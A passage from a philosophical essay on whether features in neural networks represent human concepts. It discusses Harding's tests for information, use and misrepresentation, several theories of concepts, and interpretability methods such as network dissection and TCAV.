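Information that a network could use may play no part in what it does, so *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes potential from actual use. Harding tests for actual use by making an activation less informative about a property and checking whether the network's output gets worse.

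She measures the loss of information by the entropy of the probes' outputs, which is higher when they are less certain. The entropy is 0.08 bits if a probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.99 and "verb" 0.01, and 1 bit if it gives each 0.5. The intervention must raise the entropy for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the downstream part. Checking one probe isn't enough, because the network might read the property in a way that the intervention left intact.

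The intervention must also leave other properties alone. Harding requires probes for all other properties to give approximately the same outputs before and after the intervention, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. In her example, a model has to supply the missing verb in "The man with the children … at us". An intervention meant to remove information about whether the nouns are singular or plural might also scramble information about the sentence's structure, and the model would then do worse even if it had never used the singular–plural information.

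Harding calls an intervention that meets both conditions an ablate intervention. The network uses the information if an ablate intervention makes the output worse "in an expected way". She added this qualification after the first preprint, Harding (2023), at the suggestion of a referee for the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*.

Without this qualification, almost any damage to the network could be mistaken for evidence that the model uses the information. In the referee's example, a model completes "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If the intervention changes this to 50 per cent each, that is evidence that the model was using information about whether the subject is singular. If it changes the output to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were", the model may do worse at the task, but it still distinguishes singular from plural.

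When an intervention changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret, especially in an early layer, because later layers may compensate for the missing information. Harding suggests judging an intervention by how it changes each later layer's prediction in turn, rather than by the whole network's behaviour. *Use and usability* similarly separates a state's influence on behaviour from its influence on other parts of the system, and adds that showing a state is used doesn't necessarily show what it represents.

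The demand for evidence of use has already influenced research on language models. Several teams trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, and one team described its work as extracting the model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a state carrying this information isn't a belief unless it drives behaviour. Williams and colleagues report that Marks and Tegmark responded by adding interventions to their study of truth.

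### Correcting a mistake

Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, that was trained further to judge whether sentences are grammatical. She imagines that it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and that a researcher attributes the error to a layer representing "waltzes" as a verb, as in "she waltzes". The example is meant to show how researchers could test such an explanation, whether or not it is true.

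If a layer carries no information about parts of speech, it doesn't represent them, so it can't misrepresent them. When a layer misrepresents a word's part of speech, its activations generally do carry this information, but its activation for this sentence leads the downstream part to treat the word wrongly. The following example shows how the test would work, using invented numbers.

1. Researchers train several probes for part of speech and confirm that they succeed on other sentences.
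2. They apply the probes to this sentence. The probes give "waltzes" a probability of 0.1 of being a noun and 0.9 of being a verb.
3. They alter the activation so that every probe moves towards the truth, while probes for other properties keep their outputs. If the probability of "noun" rises to 0.8, the divergence from the truth falls from 3.3 bits to 0.3.
4. They run the downstream part on the altered activation. If the probability that BERT gives to "grammatical" rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the layer had misrepresented the word. If it stays at 0.3, the explanation fails for this layer, and they can try another.

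Harding calls the alteration in step 3 a correct intervention, using "correct" as a verb. As in the test for use, the improvement must plausibly relate to the property. She recommends testing for misrepresentation on inputs the model gets wrong, and for use on inputs it gets right.

A simpler and widely used method is to replace the activation with one from another sentence where the word is clearly a noun. Harding objects that this assumes the layer represented the other sentence correctly. The replacement also puts the layer in the state it had for the other sentence, which may not be the state it would have been in if it had represented the original sentence correctly.

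### A definition without a clause for error

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) proposes a shorter definition, in which a part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions. The first, coactivation, is that the part becomes active when the input is an instance of the concept. The second, functional role, is that removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, a part that represents addition is active whenever the network adds, and without it the network can no longer solve common addition problems.

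These conditions resemble Harding's criteria for information and use, but none of them covers misrepresentation. This may be because Freiesleben has scientific representation in mind, the sense in which the variable m in Newton's law of gravity represents mass. The omission matters for the "dog" latent because, if it activates on a picture of a fox, his definition provides no way to tell whether the activation is an error or the latent represents something broader than dogs.

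Freiesleben also doesn't require researchers to hold other properties fixed. If they removed a part that a classifier needs for every image, the classifier would get worse at recognizing everything, including dogs. Harding's conditions are designed to exclude such cases.

His definition does have one advantage for judging features, in that it applies to particular parts of a model. Harding's criteria apply to a layer's activations as a whole, so a layer could pass all her tests for "dog" even if no single unit or latent represented dogs.

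Freiesleben ends by challenging researchers to show him a network whose individual units coactivate with human concepts, and in which removing those units destroys the concepts' role in prediction. If they can, he will accept that the network represents human concepts. The challenge is narrower than his definition, which also counts combinations of variables as parts. If networks encode features as directions, they could represent many human concepts without having any units that meet the challenge.

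### Which probes can stand in for the network

Harding needs probes because nobody can directly observe how the downstream part of the network reads a property. Researchers know every calculation that part performs, but it handles many properties at once, and no single step corresponds to reading "noun". A probe is plausible if it might read the property the way the network does.

Harding suggests two constraints on probes. A plausible probe should be linear, meaning that it bases its output on weighted sums of the units' activations. It should also be no larger than necessary, so researchers should discard it if a smaller probe of the same type does at least as well. She treats both constraints as revisable and says the full question of which probes qualify is still open. The first preprint discussed such constraints only informally.

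The choice of probe can change the result of an experiment. Ravfogel and colleagues developed a method that trains a linear probe to detect a property, deletes the directions the probe relies on, and repeats the process until linear probes can no longer recover the property. They found that a non-linear probe still could. If the downstream part of the network can also read the property non-linearly, an unchanged output after the deletion is no evidence that the network doesn't use it.

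The assumption of linearity has held up fairly well in language models. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no large pretrained language model that had been shown to store a variable with a causal role non-linearly. They mention small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly.

But if researchers allow any kind of reading, they risk finding representations almost everywhere. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with four inputs, A, B, C and D, that outputs 1 if A matches B and C matches D, or if neither pair matches. One component computes whether A matches B, but the circuit doesn't use the result, because another component computes the output directly from all four inputs. Under a sufficiently flexible reading, this circuit still counts as comparing each pair and then comparing the results.

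Even with suitable constraints, researchers can't check every plausible probe. Harding suggests training several and treating them as a sample. This takes little compute, because researchers can reuse the same activations for each probe.

### Holding everything else fixed

The requirement that an intervention change one property and leave all others alone can't be met literally. Every plural noun is a noun, so if the probability that a word is a plural noun stays at 0.99, the probability that it is a noun can't fall below 0.99. An intervention that makes it uncertain whether the word is a noun must therefore also lower the probability that it is a plural noun.

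Superposition causes similar trouble for unrelated properties. Suppose that only the feature with direction (−0.5, 0.87) is present in the earlier triangle of three features in two units. The activation is then (−0.5, 0.87), and its reading along that direction is 1. Deleting the direction (1, 0), which belongs to an absent feature, should make no difference, but it changes the activation to (0, 0.87) and lowers the reading to 0.75. Harding notes that such overlap is guaranteed when there are more properties than units.

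Harding therefore treats her conditions as an ideal that real experiments approximate. Researchers can control for the properties that appear in some plausible explanation of the network's behaviour, keep the change to the activation small, and compare its side effects with those of random changes of the same size. She also proposes building the control into the intervention by adjusting the activation in small steps to lower the target probe's loss, with a penalty whenever the other probes' outputs change.

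People may have no concept for some of the properties that need controlling, so no list of them is certain to be complete. If two properties cannot be separated, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which one the layer represents.

Her view of what an imperfect experiment shows changed between versions. In the first preprint, she treated whether something counts as a representation as a matter of degree, but in the revised version she says this of the experimental support instead. The revision is an improvement, because poor controls weaken the evidence that something is a representation without affecting whether it is one.

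### Dogs and foxes again

The tests don't solve the disjunction problem. Suppose that 2,000 images include 1,000 of dogs, 40 of foxes and 960 of neither. The "dog" latent is active on 960 of the dogs, all 40 foxes and none of the other images. Knowing whether the latent is active gives 0.76 bits of information about whether the image shows a dog, but 0.88 bits about whether it shows a dog or a fox. If the amount of information determined content, "dog or fox" would be the better label.

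Suppose also that the classifier labels the foxes "dog". Altering the activations for those foxes so that the probes for "dog" move towards "not a dog" might improve the output, and the layer would then count as having misrepresented foxes as dogs. Someone who favours "dog or fox" could reply that the activation was accurate and that the downstream part of the network wrongly used it as a sign of a dog. Harding acknowledges that her criteria do little to settle which content a state has.

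Geiger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about networks that almost follow a simple procedure. If such a network goes wrong on one pair of inputs, we can say either that it follows the simple procedure and misrepresents that pair, or that it perfectly follows a more complicated procedure with the exception built in. The network makes an error only under the simpler description, so misrepresentation seems possible only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate description to a more accurate one.

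They suggest two reasons for this preference. Simpler descriptions may better predict what a system will do, and a larger system may treat the exception as an error and tend to correct it. The second reason could favour the description "dog" for the latent. Further training would tend to correct the classifier's response to foxes if the training labels distinguish foxes from dogs, but not if the labellers called both animals "dog".

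### Applying the tests to latents

Harding's tests start with a property and a set of labelled examples. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers have the latent first and guess the property from the passages that activate it most. To run the tests, they have to turn this guess into a labelled dataset, choosing examples without looking at the latent's values. For "Golden Gate Bridge", the dataset should include passages about other bridges and passages that refer to the Golden Gate without naming it. Researchers can then use the latent's value as the only input to a probe.

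To test for use, researchers could set the latent to 0, which removes its contribution to the activation. But other latents and the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct may also carry information about the bridge. Probes trained on the whole layer would then still detect the bridge, so the intervention wouldn't meet Harding's condition. If the output stayed the same, the network might still be using the remaining information.

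Most text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, so removing the latent would barely change a language model's average performance, even if the latent were essential in the few passages about the bridge. Researchers should therefore choose passages in which the bridge affects what comes next and predict how the output will get worse. If the latent represents the bridge, removing it might make "San Francisco" less likely after "The Golden Gate Bridge is in", but it shouldn't affect the model's grammar.

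The autoencoder could also make it easier to hold other properties fixed. Its remaining latents are a long list of candidate properties that nobody had to label, including some that may have no name. Harding mentions automated searches for such properties as a way to extend the list of controls. However, this helps only if the latents correspond to properties that the network represents, and the tests are supposed to establish whether they do.

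If nobody can say what a latent responds to, researchers have no labels for training or scoring a probe. They can still remove the latent and record what changes, but they can't say what effect to expect or correct a mistaken activation. The tests can therefore support the claim that a network represents a concept people have, but they can't identify a concept people lack. A list of the properties that passed would make the network's representations look more human than they may be.

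## What it takes to have a human concept

A thermostat carries information about a room's temperature, uses it to control the boiler, and registers the wrong temperature if someone puts a lamp beside it. So it could represent temperature by Harding's criteria. But it has no concept of temperature, because it can't represent that yesterday was warmer than today or that soup is hotter than ice cream. A network might likewise have a state that represents dogs without having the concept of a dog.

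*Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts, which makes them crucial for categorizing, drawing inferences, learning and making decisions. There is much less agreement about what concepts are, and each theory sets different conditions for a latent named "dog" to count as the human concept.

### Definitions and prototypes

On the classical theory, a concept is a definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* explains that such a definition gives individually necessary and jointly sufficient conditions for falling under the concept. A bachelor, for example, is an unmarried man. The definition determines the concept's extension, the set of things the concept applies to.

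A network can easily compute a definition like this. Suppose u is 1 if a passage describes someone as unmarried and 0 otherwise, and m is 1 if it describes them as a man and 0 otherwise. A unit that computes ReLU(u + m − 1) then outputs 1 for bachelors and 0 for everyone else.

Few concepts can be defined this way, however, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) counts this against the theory. Defining a dog as "a four-legged animal that barks" leaves out three-legged dogs and basenjis, which rarely bark. *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) describes how people are slower and less reliable at classifying eels as fish than at classifying trout as fish. Definitions don't explain this difference, since both animals would satisfy any definition of a fish.

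Otsuka also reports an older objection to the idea that people form concepts by ignoring differences. Ignoring the differences between cherries and raw meat produces "red, juicy food", which many philosophers consider too arbitrary to be a useful concept. Naming latents has the same problem, because a researcher can find something in common among almost any set of passages.

Wittgenstein argued that games have no defining property in common and belong together because of overlapping similarities, like members of a family. Prototype theories develop this idea by treating a concept as a typical example, or prototype, with which people compare new cases. One simple measure of the difference between two things a and b is

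distance(a, b) = w₁|x₁(a) − x₁(b)| + w₂|x₂(a) − x₂(b)| + …

where each x is a score for one property and each w is that property's weight. Suppose that barking has a weight of 2, while having four legs and living with people each have a weight of 1. The prototype of a dog scores 1 on all three. A basenji scores 0 for barking, so its distance from the prototype is 2. A wolf also scores 0 for living with people, so its distance is 3. If everything within 2.5 of the prototype counts as a dog, the basenji is an unusual dog and the wolf isn't a dog at all.

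Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that when a property doesn't come in degrees, a latent's graded value is better understood as how strongly the input suggests the property or makes it relevant. A dog latent might therefore have a higher value on a long passage about a basenji than on a passing mention of a Labrador, even though the Labrador is the more typical dog.

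### Theories and atoms

If a surgeon altered a dog to look exactly like a cat, most adults would say that it was still a dog, even though it would now be closer to the prototype of a cat. The theory theory explains this judgment by saying that the concept of a dog belongs to a body of beliefs that works like a scientific theory. These might include the beliefs that dogs have dog parents and that an animal's insides matter more than its appearance. On this theory, a "dog" latent would need to be connected to states that play the role of these beliefs. The theory inherits the problem of holism, since two people who disagree about dogs might turn out to have different concepts of a dog.

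Jerry Fodor rejected all three theories in his book *Concepts*, which Stainton and Viger (2000) summarise in a review. He argued that most concepts that correspond to single words are atoms, with no definition, prototype or theory inside them. He held that a concept's meaning is the information it carries, so the concept "dog" is about dogs whatever its owner believes about them. He also required concepts to be particular items in the mind, to apply to things, and to combine into thoughts.

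Prototypes don't easily meet the last requirement. A goldfish is a typical pet fish but is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish, so the prototype of "pet fish" doesn't follow from the prototypes of "pet" and "fish".

Atomism is the theory that makes it easiest to identify a concept with a single latent, because the latent wouldn't need any particular connections to other latents. It also allows two latents to be different concepts even if they respond to the same things. "Dog" and "Canis familiaris" apply to the same animals, for example, but someone could have one concept without the other. Fodor thinks something in the person's head distinguishes such concepts.

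The theories are easier to combine than this debate suggests. In *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, Laurence and Margolis (1999) propose that concepts are atomic representations linked to several types of structure. A latent could then be the atomic representation, and its links to the rest of the network could supply a prototype and some beliefs.

### Combining concepts freely

Another approach is to ask what someone with a concept can do. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, under which anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G". For example, someone who can think that the dog is hungry and that the cat is asleep can also think that the dog is asleep. Evans allowed exceptions for combinations that make no sense, such as "Tuesday is hungry".

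The constraint separates concepts from a collection of detectors. Someone with concepts of 20 animals and 30 properties can think 600 thoughts of the form "a is F". A system with a separate detector for each situation would need 600 detectors, and losing one would leave the other 599 intact.

Evans wrote about human thought, but animals can also combine representations. In *Putting Thoughts to Work*, Camp (2009) imagines a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treats a third dog as a threat. The first dog seems to have separate representations of the other two dogs and of the roles they can play. Vervet monkeys, by contrast, have a state for each type of predator, and each state leads to a suitable action. Camp calls this systematic only in a thin sense, because each type of representation is independent of the others.

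*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) draws on a related proposal by Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels. They considered Alex, a parrot that could report whether two objects differed in colour or shape, even for objects new to him. They concluded that having one concept requires a small network of others. To have the concept "red", an animal also needs concepts of a contrasting colour and of at least two contrasting properties of another kind, such as round and square, that it can combine with the colours.

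Adding directions together lets a network represent several features at once, but addition alone doesn't record which property belongs to which thing. Let d, c, h and s be the directions for "dog", "cat", "hungry" and "asleep". If an activation represents "the dog is hungry and the cat is asleep" as d + h + c + s, it represents "the dog is asleep and the cat is hungry" as d + s + c + h, which is the same activation.

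Language models can avoid this problem because they compute a separate activation for each token. In Beckmann and Queloz's example, "a scared, winged creature", a component called an attention head can find the adjectives and add information about them to the activation at "creature". If the sentence also mentioned a sleeping cat, information about sleep could go to the activation at "cat" instead.

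Language models can write countless different sentences about dogs, but this doesn't show that they use the same latent for all of them. A model might use one latent for dogs that bark, another for dogs at shows and a third for dogs in cartoons. To satisfy the constraint, the "dog" latent, or some other state that stays the same, would have to contribute to the model's handling of sleeping dogs, expensive dogs and dogs on the Moon.

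### Thinking about absent things

Camp argues that an animal's representational abilities are concepts only if the animal can systematically recombine them and can also use them when it isn't confronting the things they represent. Camp finds the first condition too permissive on its own. Many animals meet the second, for example by representing food in a distant place and finding a new route to it.

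Shea's *Concepts as Plug & Play Devices* (2022) makes a similar point about people. Most research on concepts is about categorisation, partly because experimenters can present a stimulus and record the response. But people also use concepts to work out what to do when nothing in front of them has prompted the thought.

A text model's stimuli are words, so a "dog" latent that responds only to "dog", "puppy" and "leash" depends on its stimuli as much as a thermostat depends on heat. The model never encounters a dog, so using the latent without a dog present is too easy a test of independence from the stimulus. A better test is whether the latent becomes active and affects the answer when a problem involves dogs but the text has not mentioned them or anything closely associated with them.

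Human thoughts have causes too, so Camp's requirement can't be that a thought has none. This weakens the objection that the latent is still responding to the prompt, only in a more complicated way. A language model also reads its own output as it writes, so a long answer can move well away from the original prompt. It is less clear whether this amounts to the unprompted thinking that Shea describes, because someone still has to start the process.

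### When a concept counts as human

These are requirements for any concept, whoever has it. Freiesleben avoids defining concepts and begins with two roles he thinks people can agree on. A concept applies to some things and not to others, as "metro" applies to the systems in Munich and London, and it enables its owner to perform certain tasks. Having a concept can be a matter of degree. For example, a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones has partly learned the concept of addition.

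Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. This definition rightly allows the set of human concepts to change over time. Nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago, and prehistoric hunters probably had concepts that no one now understands. The definition also includes specialist concepts, such as those that only a few chemists use.

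The test is too weak for judging what researchers find in networks. Suppose they study a latent that responds to dogs and, in poor light, to foxes. They call this category "dox", use the word in their papers and understand each other. "Dox" now counts as a human concept, although nobody had the concept before and the latent hasn't changed. Any latent that researchers could describe would pass too, so the claim that networks learn human concepts would be almost impossible to refute.

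One fix is to ask whether people had the concept before anyone examined the network. Even then, matching a concept that only one chemist knows would support a much weaker claim than matching one that most readers of the label share. Researchers who claim that a feature matches a human concept should therefore specify which people have that concept.

The requirement to communicate may also be too strict. Someone might reliably recognise a composer's style without being able to explain it to anyone, and it seems odd to conclude that no human concept is involved. Freiesleben doesn't say how effective the communication has to be.

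### Boge's proxies

A state in a network could function like a human concept without being that concept. Boge calls such states functional concept proxies. A state is a proxy for a concept, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays all the same causal roles as the concept in those tasks but fails to do so in at least one task outside the set.

One of Boge's examples is SciNet, a network trained to predict the position of a swinging pendulum. Its narrowest layer had three units. One tracked the pendulum's damping, another tracked the spring constant in its equation of motion, and the third was barely active. SciNet had found the same two quantities that physicists use, without being taught any physics. Boge accepts that its success depended on proxies for these concepts, but denies that it had the concepts themselves, because it probably lacked their links to other concepts in physics.

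Boge has two reasons for denying that present networks have concepts. One is that there is little evidence that they are conscious, and some philosophers think that mental representation depends on consciousness. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, defines concepts as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts, so a network would need conscious thought to have them. Boge puts less weight on this reason because many theories allow unconscious representations.

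Boge's main reason is that people can keep enriching a concept by connecting it to others. A student may begin a course on epigenetics knowing only that the word sounds like "genetics", and end it with a detailed concept. Boge doubts that networks can match this, because their architecture limits the connections and they are trained for a single objective, though he concedes that brains have a finite number of connections too. A network that recognises dogs might have no link between "dog" and "leg", and would then fail at a new problem that required it.

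Boge finds further evidence in a network that generated pictures of bedrooms and other scenes. Some of its units produced objects such as trees, but others produced greyish-violet smudges. Researchers improved the pictures by switching the smudge units off. No person would learn that smudges belong in bedrooms along with beds. Boge concludes that the network had learned correlations between patterns of pixels, not concepts of objects. He interprets adversarial examples the same way.

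This conclusion doesn't follow from the smudges alone, because someone with an eye condition may see smudges in every bedroom and still have the concept of a bed. A system that learns correlations may also have concepts, since correlations may be how a network or a brain acquires them. The missing links are stronger evidence, but whether they are missing depends on the system. A network trained only on pendulums has little chance to connect "damping" to anything else, whereas a language model is trained on text about dogs in biology, law and fiction. It can also use new information about dogs from its prompt without any change to its weights. Boge himself expected that it would be easier to defend attributing concepts to networks with several kinds of input.

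His definition also covers a very wide range of systems. Boge says that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", because its designers built it that way. A thermostat would presumably have one for "too cold". Calling the "dog" latent a proxy is therefore not very informative until someone specifies the tasks in which it works like the concept. If it fails only in very unusual tasks, it may differ from the human concept no more than a child's concept of addition differs from an adult's.

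### Buckner's case for abstraction

The philosopher Cameron Buckner gives a more favourable account of what networks learn. Empiricists such as John Locke held that people acquire concepts from experience, but struggled to explain how. Every triangle anyone has seen is equilateral, isosceles or scalene, but the concept of a triangle has to cover all three kinds. In a 2018 paper, Buckner argued that deep convolutional networks, which process images, show how a system can form general categories from particular examples, a process he calls transformational abstraction.

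A convolutional network applies the same small detector at many positions in an image. It then often groups neighbouring positions and keeps only the highest value in each group. Suppose a detector for pointed ears, applied to a picture of a dog, gives the values 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 at the four positions in one group. The next layer receives 0.9. If the dog moves slightly and the values become 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.1, the next layer still receives 0.9. Repeating these steps over many layers can make the network's response depend less on where the dog is and how it is standing.

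The argument works best against the claim that abstraction requires innate concepts. The network starts without a category for dogs and learns one that works on new photographs. Boge leaves open whether this supports empiricism, since one might instead compare the process to the mind's spontaneous activity in Kant's philosophy.

Having a concept takes more than ignoring changes in position and pose. Newen and Bartels require more abstraction than grouping similar stimuli, and a classifier can recognise dogs in any pose without being able to think about an absent one. Learning to ignore these changes also doesn't guarantee that the resulting category is the human one. Freiesleben notes that Buckner doesn't claim that networks learn human concepts or store them in individual units. Buckner's account explains how a "dog" latent in an image classifier could arise from examples, but it doesn't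 settle whether the latent applies to the same things as the word.

### Beckmann and Queloz's tiers

Beckmann and Queloz argue that forming features gives language models a basic kind of understanding. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp connections, and distinguish three tiers:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing. A model has it when one feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions and in many languages.
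- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects features to form facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. It can also involve keeping track of changes, as when a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello represents the current position.
- **Principled understanding** replaces separate facts with a rule that generates them. Their main example is a small network that learned addition modulo 113, in which 55 + 71 = 13, and could then solve problems that were not in its training data.

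They accept that a feature's response to the bridge isn't enough for the first tier, because any model that compresses text efficiently will have internal variables that correlate with things in the world. As in Harding's criteria, the model must also use the feature and be able to misapply it.

Their case for the last condition varies in strength. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can judge the application correct or incorrect, but people can also judge a thermostat's reading incorrect. The alternative is that training gives a feature the function of representing the bridge, but this depends on the disputed theories of function.

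Beckmann and Queloz also draw on conceptual role theories. They describe how a layer can respond to an active "cat" feature by activating "mammal" and "furriness". For the "dog" latent, such links are evidence of a conceptual role beyond detection. But the same mechanism stores ordinary facts, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco. If nothing in the network separates the links that define a concept from those that record facts that happen to be true, the boundary between the first two tiers depends on a distinction that philosophers have long disputed, a dispute Beckmann and Queloz set aside.

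They describe features as functionally analogous to human concepts, which is a more modest conclusion than the word "understanding" may suggest. Boge could largely accept this description while calling the features proxies. The remaining disagreement is about how much of a concept's role a state must play before it should be called a concept rather than an analogue of one.

### Dogs and text about dogs

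A latent that detects text about dogs and one that serves as the concept "dog" could be most active on the same passages. The prompts below could help separate them. The entries are predictions of what each kind of latent would do, not experimental results.

| Prompt | Detector of dog-related text | Concept of a dog |
|---|---|---|
| "She bought a hot dog at the station" | May respond to the word "dog" | Has no effect on how the model treats the food |
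| "Burglars listen at the door first. What are they listening for?" | Stays inactive until the answer mentions a dog | Becomes active beforehand and helps produce the answer |
| "There was no dog in the house, so when the doorbell rang …" | Makes "barking" more likely | Helps to make "barking" less likely |
| "The dog weighed more than the piano" | Makes "barked" and "leash" more likely | Helps the model infer that nobody could lift the dog |

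The prompt about the empty house is especially useful because both kinds of latent should be active on it. Someone who thinks "there is no dog" is using the concept of a dog, so activity here isn't a mistake. The two kinds differ in whether later layers combine the latent with "no" or just make every word associated with dogs more likely.

Fodor could still identify the concept with the latent and say that the rest of the network uses it to make these inferences. But if a concept consists partly of its role in inference, the latent is at most one part of the concept, and the label "dog" applies to the latent together with its connections. The prompts also don't settle whether the latent refers to dogs. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, even a latent that supported every correct inference about dogs would need the right causal history to be about them.

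A model may also contain both kinds of latent and use them together. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes several sports more likely, while another responds to the name and makes basketball more likely. A model could similarly answer a question about dogs by using the concept of a dog, a detector of the topic, or both. Showing that it has the concept therefore doesn't show that it used the concept for a particular answer.

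## Evidence from what features respond to

Researchers usually name a unit, direction or latent after the inputs that make it active. This evidence is easy to collect, since it only requires running the network on images or text. How well it supports a name depends on which inputs the researchers examine and how they decide what those inputs have in common.

### Matching units to labelled images

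In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested the units of image classifiers against images labelled for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Because these units have a value at each position in an image, they could check whether a unit was active where a concept appeared.

1. Run all the images through the network and find the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions.
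2. Mark the areas of each image where the unit exceeds that value.
3. Compare the marked areas with the areas labelled for each concept. The score is the total area that belongs to both, divided by the total area that belongs to at least one. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
4. Count the unit as a detector of its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

Freiesleben finds the results unimpressive. He objects that even the best examples reach only about 30 per cent and that the threshold of 0.04 is surprisingly low and unexplained. He is right about the examples. The highest score Bau and colleagues show on their project's web page is 0.293, for a unit matched to trains. But IoU is a strict measure. Two regions of equal size score only 0.3 when they share 46 per cent of their area. At the threshold of 0.04, they share less than 8 per cent.

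Bau and colleagues report that changing the 0.04 threshold alters how many units count as detectors, but not how the networks rank against each other. That justifies using the threshold to compare networks, but it doesn't show that a unit that barely passes represents the concept.

The cut-off in step 1 also limits the score. Eleven colour names cover every pixel in the collection, so the average colour covers about 9 per cent of the total area. A unit that marks 0.5 per cent of the area could score at most about 0.055 for such a colour, even if it responded only to that colour. So a low score can result from the cut-off as well as from a poor match.

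Freiesleben adds that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit in ResNet, the most interpretable network by this measure, and that up to 37 of its units match "airplane". These findings count against the idea that each human concept has its own unit. The network could still represent airplanes, with many units each carrying part of the information.

Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. Raters looked at the image areas that most activated each unit of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and decided whether a phrase described most of them. Among the units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 per cent of the method's labels and 91 per cent of labels written by people in the last convolutional layer. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent.

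In another experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether units are easier to interpret than other directions. They replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random directions at right angles to each other, and the number of concepts with a matching detector fell by 80 per cent. The new directions carried the same information, since the next layer could reverse the rotation. A layer's activations can therefore contain the same information about airplanes whether or not any one unit matches "airplane".

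Räz's *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023) raises two philosophical objections. The first is Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, that the best explanation on a list may still be false if the true one isn't on the list. Network dissection always picks from its 1,197 concepts, so it can't find any others. Letting people describe the images freely removes this limit but runs into the second objection, W. V. O. Quine's indeterminacy of reference. Where people see an airplane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and the marked area would be the same in both cases. An earlier version of the paper, *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (2022), uses the phrase "a tube with wings" instead.

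### Generating an image for a unit

Activation maximisation needs no labelled images. Researchers start from a random image, repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise a unit's value, and then decide what the resulting image shows. Without constraints that favour natural-looking images, the result can be an unrecognisable pattern, but Räz warns that these constraints may themselves introduce features.

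Freiesleben discusses a unit for which three runs, with slightly different starting points and objectives, produced images resembling cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. He concludes that no single image is representative of a unit. The images show that the unit can respond strongly to several kinds of pattern, but not how often it responds to each in real photographs. Also, people who expect to find familiar objects in an ambiguous picture tend to see them.

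### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues start with a concept and look for a direction that matches it. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), can check whether stripes influence a classifier's "zebra" label.

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Some of their experiments used only 30 pictures of a concept.
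2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction at right angles to its boundary is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate how the network's score for "zebra", h, would change if the activation moved slightly along v. This sensitivity is S = ∇h · v, where ∇h lists the effect on h of a small increase in each unit.
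5. Calculate the TCAV score, which is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.
6. Repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and reject the result unless the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

In a layer with two units, for example, if ∇h = (0.5, −0.2) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then S = 0.3 − 0.16 = 0.14. Because S is positive, moving the layer's activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the network's output for "zebra" on this photograph. If S is positive for 80 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph would score 1.

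Kim and colleagues found that two widely used classifiers relied on red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. These results are plausible, but the method defines a concept only by the pictures someone chose. Freiesleben gives the example of a sample in which basketballs are the only orange objects, so the vector meant to represent "basketball" may represent "orange" instead.

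The repetitions in step 6 replace the random pictures but keep the basketballs, so the vector for "orange" would pass the test. Something similar may have happened when Kim and colleagues trained a vector on pictures of CEOs and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, which they suggest may relate to the ties or suits a CEO might wear. The vector may have captured business clothes and nothing about running a company.

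To check that a classifier is detecting basketballs and not just the colour orange, researchers can add basketballs of other colours to the sample, or train the classifier to separate basketballs from other orange objects. Kim and colleagues use such comparisons to separate related concepts, such as stripes from dots and mesh. But each comparison rules out only an alternative that someone thought of. As Räz points out, any sample includes only some of the things a concept applies to, and many concepts fit the same sample.

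Räz suggests testing for the same concept with several methods, because agreement between independent methods is better evidence than any one result. This helps only if the methods don't share a weakness. Activation maximisation doesn't use the sample of basketballs, so if it produced an image of a grey ball with curved seams, that would be evidence against the feature representing "orange". Network dissection wouldn't provide this check if its labelled basketballs were all orange too.

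### Scoring a latent's label

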